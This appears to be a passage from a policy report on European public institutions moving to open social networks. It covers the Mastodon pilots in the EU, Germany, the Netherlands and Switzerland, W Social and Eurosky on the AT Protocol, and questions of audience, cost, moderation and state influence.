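The European Commission's Mastodon address ends in europa.eu, and the Commission cites this in its profile as proof that the account is official. Only someone who controls the EU's domain could have set up a server there. On the AT Protocol, an institution can use its domain as its account name after adding a short record to the domain.

An institution's own domain is better evidence of who runs an account than a badge whose meaning a company can change, as Twitter did in 2023. But readers still have to know the right domain and notice a lookalike. The domain also doesn't prove that a post is accurate or that no intruder has taken over the account.

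Owning a domain does not by itself guarantee that an institution can easily leave its host. On the AT Protocol, a shared directory matches each account's permanent identifier to its current host. The host usually holds the keys that authorise a move, so an institution should register its own recovery key before any dispute starts. On Mastodon, an account that moves to a different server can take its followers but not its old posts. A ministry whose server runs on its own domain can keep its posts by moving the whole server to another hosting company.

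### The Mastodon pilots

| Trial | Period | Accounts | Known audience | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Voice and EU Video | April 2022 to May 2024 | 40 and 6 | No total | Closed because no institution would take over the servers |
| German federal server | Still open in May 2026 | 98 active | Varies widely by account | Continues |
| Dutch government server | From July 2023 | Room for about 20 organisations at first | No total | Government announced a permanent service from 2025 |
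| Swiss federal server | September 2023 to September 2024 | 6 | About 3,500 followers | Closed because it missed its targets |

#### The European Union

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, opened two services on 28 April 2022. EU Voice used Mastodon, and EU Video used PeerTube, free software for sharing videos. The Commission's informatics department helped with the technology, according to the European Commission's *DG Informatics joins EU Voice and EU Video* (2022).

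The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) planned a one-year pilot, extended it to two years and declared it a success. But it had limited resources and could not find another institution to run its two servers, so it closed them on 18 May 2024. *EU closing up shop in Fediverse because nobody wants to run servers*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, called this absurd for a union with an annual budget of more than €180 billion. On the evening the news broke, the European Commission promised to stay on Mastodon with a larger team, and it now runs its own server.

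The European Conservative's *European Union's Anti-Musk 'Twitter Alternative' Closes With Only 18 Active Users* treated the pilot as a failure. But EU Voice gave accounts only to institutions and their senior figures, so the 18 were probably accounts in recent use, not readers. More than half of the 40 accounts were therefore probably inactive. According to the article, Margrethe Vestager, then one of the EU's most prominent regulators of technology companies, seems never to have used hers.

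There is little evidence about how many people follow public institutions on open networks. *The EC Fediverse Pilot*, a discussion among supporters, noted early on that the head of the informatics department had 191 followers on EU Voice and 279 on Twitter. A technical official's followers are more likely than most people to try new software, so these figures are weak evidence of how many followers a health or transport agency would attract.

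FediVariety, a research group, later studied the pilot through information requests to 21 institutions and ten interviews. Mackles and Noyman, who are also registered lobbyists for wider use of the fediverse, reported in *A fantastic fedivariety circus* that a server takes at most three hours to set up and as little as half an hour a month to run. Their estimate apparently covers the technical work, but not writing posts, answering citizens or taking responsibility when the server fails. That responsibility could explain why no institution wanted a service that takes so little time to run. Mackles and Noyman also blame short-term project funding, and admit that the software is not yet quite fit for purpose.

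#### Germany and the Netherlands

Germany's data protection commissioner, whose office ordered the government to close its Facebook page, runs an alternative server at social.bund.de. Other federal bodies can also use it, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *So gelingt der Einstieg ins Fediverse* (2026). The server's page lists 98 active users, meaning official accounts rather than readers. The commissioner's account has had about 45,000 followers but the German parliament's has had fewer than 3,000, so sharing a server evidently doesn't give every institution a large audience.

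The Dutch interior ministry opened its Mastodon server in July 2023 and promoted it as an alternative to Twitter. Computable's *Overheid start met eigen Mastodon* (2023) reports that ICTU, a public body that runs government IT projects, set it up and that the tax authority was among the first users. Digitale Overheid's *Mastodon-server overheid in gebruik bij eerste organisaties* (2023) adds that citizens with accounts on other servers could follow and reply to these bodies.

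In the May 2024 slides *Platform building in the fediverse*, Maljaars (2024) described the technical support as "best effort", which would be too little for emergency information. According to the newsletter Fediverse Report, the government concluded two months later that the pilot strengthened its "digital autonomy" and announced a shared service for every level of government from 2025.

Amsterdam opened its own Mastodon server in January 2023, and the city council decides who can have an account there, according to SIDN's *Mastodon is an open and transparent alternative to centralised social media*. A month later, Dutch universities began a shared pilot through SURF, their IT cooperative. Students and researchers could log in with their university accounts, so they did not have to choose among thousands of servers, which puts off many newcomers. According to *Mastodon pilot for research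 and education*, SURF planned to develop the rules together with the institutions.

#### Switzerland

The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which supports the government, gave its Mastodon pilot one year and set conditions for continuing. The pilot's six accounts had about 3,500 followers in total and drew few likes, reposts or comments. The Swiss Times' *The Federal Chancellery says goodbye to Mastodon* (2024) quotes the Chancellery as saying that comparable accounts on X and Instagram had many more followers. The Chancellery also cited Mastodon's falling number of active users worldwide, according to the translated announcement in *After a year of operation, Switzerland's government closes its Mastodon instance* (2024).

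Even if nobody followed more than one of the accounts, their 3,500 followers would be about 0.04 per cent of Switzerland's population. The comparison with X is still somewhat unfair, because official accounts there had more than a decade to gather followers, many of whom may no longer log in. X's ranked feed also leaves out some posts from accounts people follow. The Chancellery would have learned more by comparing how many people saw the same notice on each network, but given how few reactions its Mastodon posts received, more people would very probably have seen it on X.

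The Dutch and Swiss governments drew opposite conclusions from similar pilots because the Dutch government valued having a server the state controls, even with few readers, while the Swiss Chancellery wanted an audience that justified the work.

### W Social: an open protocol and a private company

In June 2026 several EU institutions moved their Bluesky accounts to W Social, the Swedish company whose count of politicians on X was cited earlier. Rossini (2026) found in *W Social, Public Institutions and the Theater of European Digital Sovereignty* that the Commission, the European Central Bank and both their presidents had changed host. Five days later W opened a trial version to invited users, and the Commission encouraged its Facebook followers to register.

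Creatives Unite's *EU Institutions Back European Rival to X* (2026) reports that W's largest shareholder is We Don't Have Time, a Swedish climate media company with a 25 per cent stake, and that the EU neither owns nor funds the network. W's chief executive, Anna Zeiter, told the launch event that "only Europeans can be shareholders", according to Brussels Signal's *EU establishment rallies behind new European and anti-Musk social network W* (2026). This restriction would prevent an American takeover, but a European owner can also abuse control over a feed.

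Critics objected most to W keeping its code secret. On 3 June the Commission had published a plan to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology, partly through open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. W had earlier published code adapted from Bluesky's, but removed it from public view some time after 9 March. *Europe's W Social Bet Tests its Vision of Digital Sovereignty* (Kirkwood, 2026) quotes Nicholas Gates of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, as saying that the choice "doesn't reflect well" on the Commission's strategy. LeafPlaza, a competitor, filed a complaint that EU leaders had given W publicity without publishing any criteria for choosing it. LeafPlaza has an interest in the matter, but public bodies normally have to explain why they favour one supplier.

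W Social's *Answers to your Questions* confirms that the company is for-profit and that its app is not fully open source. W says it withdrew the code to review security, privacy, licensing and commercial questions, and will republish the parts it took from others, with its improvements. W also says that it has received no EU money and that users can always move their accounts, posts and followers to another AT Protocol service.

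This promise matters more to an institution than the code does. The Commission kept its followers when it moved from Bluesky's host to W's, which no institution can do when it leaves X or Facebook. Although the move angered supporters of open networks, it is good evidence that open networks work as intended. But Bluesky did not try to stop the Commission, so the move does not show what would happen in a dispute.

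Open Future cites reports that people can use W's app only if W also hosts their account. This would not contradict W's promise, because the Commission could still move its account elsewhere and keep its followers. Its staff would then have to use another app.

W also depends on its competitor Bluesky. In late June, Bluesky's relay limited traffic from W, apparently to stop spam, and new W users could not post, comment or edit their profiles for several days. Hosting data in Europe did not prevent this, because their posts still had to pass through an American company's relay. W says it is building more of its own infrastructure and now offers its own AppView alongside Bluesky's.

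#### Identity checks and replies

Anyone can read public posts on W without an account. To post or reply, people must prove their identity with a passport or identity card and a selfie. A separate company, W Identity, does the check and normally deletes the documents afterwards. W Social receives an identifier, the document's country and the person's year of birth, and publicly displays the country and age range. The check should make impostors and automated accounts rarer. It may also deter people who want to criticise a government under another name, even if W handles the data as promised.

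People can reply to the Commission from Bluesky without showing a passport. However, W's AppView shows only verified users, so officials who use it will miss those replies unless they switch to Bluesky's AppView. An institution could appear open to criticism from anyone while its press office sees only part of that criticism.

It is unclear how many people W reaches, because W Social gives no separate figure for its own service. The company advertises access to more than 45 million users, but that figure covers the whole AT Protocol network and probably includes inactive accounts. Its survey of European public figures found 876 active "on W / AT-proto", which also includes people on Bluesky. Of these, 376 were in Britain and none in Italy, where 139 were on X.

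### Eurosky, European.Social and the citizens' initiative

Eurosky is a non-profit alternative to W that uses the same protocol. The Dutch Modal Foundation runs it and publishes its code and development plan. Users can open an account with a European host, or move their Bluesky account to one, and use it in dozens of apps, including Eurosky's own app, mu.

Eurosky's *Building Europe's social web infrastructure* lists only two of nine components as finished and two, including the relay, as in progress. Open Future says the relay is already running, so the list may be out of date. An institution that moved to Eurosky today would have a more transparent host than W, but it would still depend partly on Bluesky because Eurosky does not yet have its own AppView and moderation service.

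Eurosky, Mastodon and ten other organisations founded the European.Social alliance, which launched its declaration in Amsterdam on 5 June 2026. The alliance's *The European Social Stack* asks governments and municipalities to publish "preferentially on open European social media" and to fund it. The word "preferentially" allows an institution to keep its Facebook page. The alliance formally launched in Berlin on 4 November. At that point it had the support of more than 150 organisations and nearly 700 individuals, according to PublicSpaces (2026).

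The alliance plans to build Eurobridge, a European service that would carry posts between ActivityPub and the AT Protocol. A ministry could then write a notice once and reach followers on both networks. W3C SocialCG's *Statement on discourse about ActivityPub and AT Protocol* points out that Bridgy Fed already connects the two protocols, so the idea is technically sound. Anders_S (2026) reports in *European.social* that developers planned their first technical workshop for 17 and 18 November.

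European.Social has many supporters but little money so far. Menhard (2026) reports in *Mehr Europa wagen* that it was discussing just under €1 million in public funding. At the launch, a communications consultant accompanying a W Social executive asked how the company could join, which not everyone present welcomed. The declaration accepts commercial and advertising-funded networks but calls for open-source software. The alliance will have to decide whether W Social, which is closed-source and requires passports, can belong to it.

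A separate proposal would create a public-service network for the whole EU. Two Czech organisers, František Tichý and Lukáš Mikulecký, registered a European citizens' initiative for it on 4 March 2026. This procedure lets citizens ask the Commission to propose a law. The organisers have from 1 September 2026 to 1 September 2027 to collect a million signatures, an average of more than 2,700 a day. By late October they had 22, which may reflect poor publicity more than public opinion. If they succeed, the Commission would only have to consider the request and explain its decision, although European Public Social Network, the campaign's website, says that the EU must act.

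### Audience, cost and moderation

Open networks' small audiences are the best reason for most institutions not to rely on them. Euractiv's *Inside the Commission's favourite European social network* (2026) reports that Mastodon has about a million active users, down from a peak of up to two million. Even if all of them lived in the EU, they would make up about 0.2 per cent of its population. The AT Protocol network is larger but still much smaller than Facebook.

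Supporters reply that institutions should go first and draw others in, and the Commission has begun to do this. In spring 2026 its website began directing visitors to Mastodon instead of X, although Kirkwood notes that the Commission still relies heavily on X and LinkedIn. Follower counts also miss some readers, since people can read the Commission's Mastodon posts without an account or through a web feed, as Rossini points out in *Openness, transparency and reach*. A council that posts short notices on Mastodon could also display them on its website. This makes an account useful even with few followers, but it doesn't reach people who only use Facebook.

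Cost depends on how much an institution wants to control. One Mastodon server for twenty agencies costs little, while building a full alternative to Bluesky's infrastructure would cost far more. The Commission's latest call for proposals offers €1.48 million for a social media service based on an open protocol. That could pay for development but is unlikely to cover years of moderation at the scale of a large platform. The EU pilot closed because it had no permanent owner, so councils would be wise to ask who will fund a server in the long term before they join it.

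Mackles and Noyman found that moderation caused little trouble during the EU pilot. A server that hosts only official accounts has few users of its own to moderate, but its staff still have to deal with abuse and illegal material in replies. The small audience may also have kept the workload light. If millions of people joined, spammers and propagandists would follow. Connected Places' *Fediverse news for May 2026* (2026) already reports a Russian botnet, a group of automated accounts, on the fediverse.

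Shared moderation tools could spare each council from building its own. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which funds open-source software, is paying for optional tools that check posts for spam and illegal material. According to Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026), server operators should have them by mid-2027. European.Social also wants to share policies and threat assessments. This would help small servers, but if most of them adopted the same blocklist, one wrong entry could hide an institution or a critic from much of the network.

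New legal duties may also burden small operators more than Meta. Felix Hlatky, Mastodon's executive director, called the EU's planned age checks "a slap in the face", because they would force his organisation to collect data it deliberately avoids. The EU would then be promoting Mastodon as an alternative while making it harder to run.

### State influence

Citizens use social networks to criticise the state, so they have reason to distrust one that the state runs or pays for. The risk of censorship is small on the German and Commission servers, because citizens' accounts are on other servers. If someone replies to a ministry from another server, the ministry can block that person and remove the reply from its own page, but it cannot delete the original from the other server or close the person's account. On Facebook, Meta can close a critic's account, although the ministry cannot.

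Public funding for shared software and moderation gives governments more influence over social networks. A minister who dislikes a network's decisions could let its grant expire without ordering it to remove a post. European.Social's first permanent board is due to come from associations and institutions in the countries that lead Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium of EU states. This may help European.Social obtain funding, but it may also make its independence harder to prove.

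Open Future's *Fostering Plurality, Integrity and Safety in Digital Public Spaces* (2026) argues that regulation cannot create alternatives to the dominant platforms. This is a good argument for public investment, because alternatives need funding and advertisers, like governments, have their own interests. Long-term grants from several countries, awarded by a body that ministers cannot instruct, would reduce the risk of government influence. Open-source code also helps, because others could continue the work if a government withdrew its money.

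The proposed public-service network carries the greatest risk, because citizens would hold their accounts on it and would have to prove their identity. Its organisers promise political neutrality and direct funding from citizens. They would remove only illegal posts and add expert context to false ones. But someone would have to choose the experts, and a government accused of lying would have a strong interest in who was chosen. An open protocol would limit the damage, since users who distrusted those choices could move to another service without losing their followers.

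### What would count as success

An open network would succeed if fewer people heard official news only through a commercial platform. In the contaminated water example, 2,052 people heard about the problem only through Facebook when the town could not use phone alerts. If 0.2 per cent of them used Mastodon and saw the notice there, the town would reach four people that way. To reduce its dependence on Facebook by a quarter, it would have to reach 513. A town could measure its progress by surveying residents after a routine notice each year. At current levels of Mastodon use, it should expect to fall short for some time.

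An institution can test sooner whether it is free to leave its host. It could use its own backup and keys to restore its account at a second host, without help from the first, and then publish a notice. If nearly all its followers received the notice within a day, the institution would have a degree of independence that it cannot get on X or Facebook. It should also check that citizens can reply without showing identity documents to anyone, and that other readers can see those replies. The Commission has accounts on both protocols and a team to manage them, so it could run both tests now.
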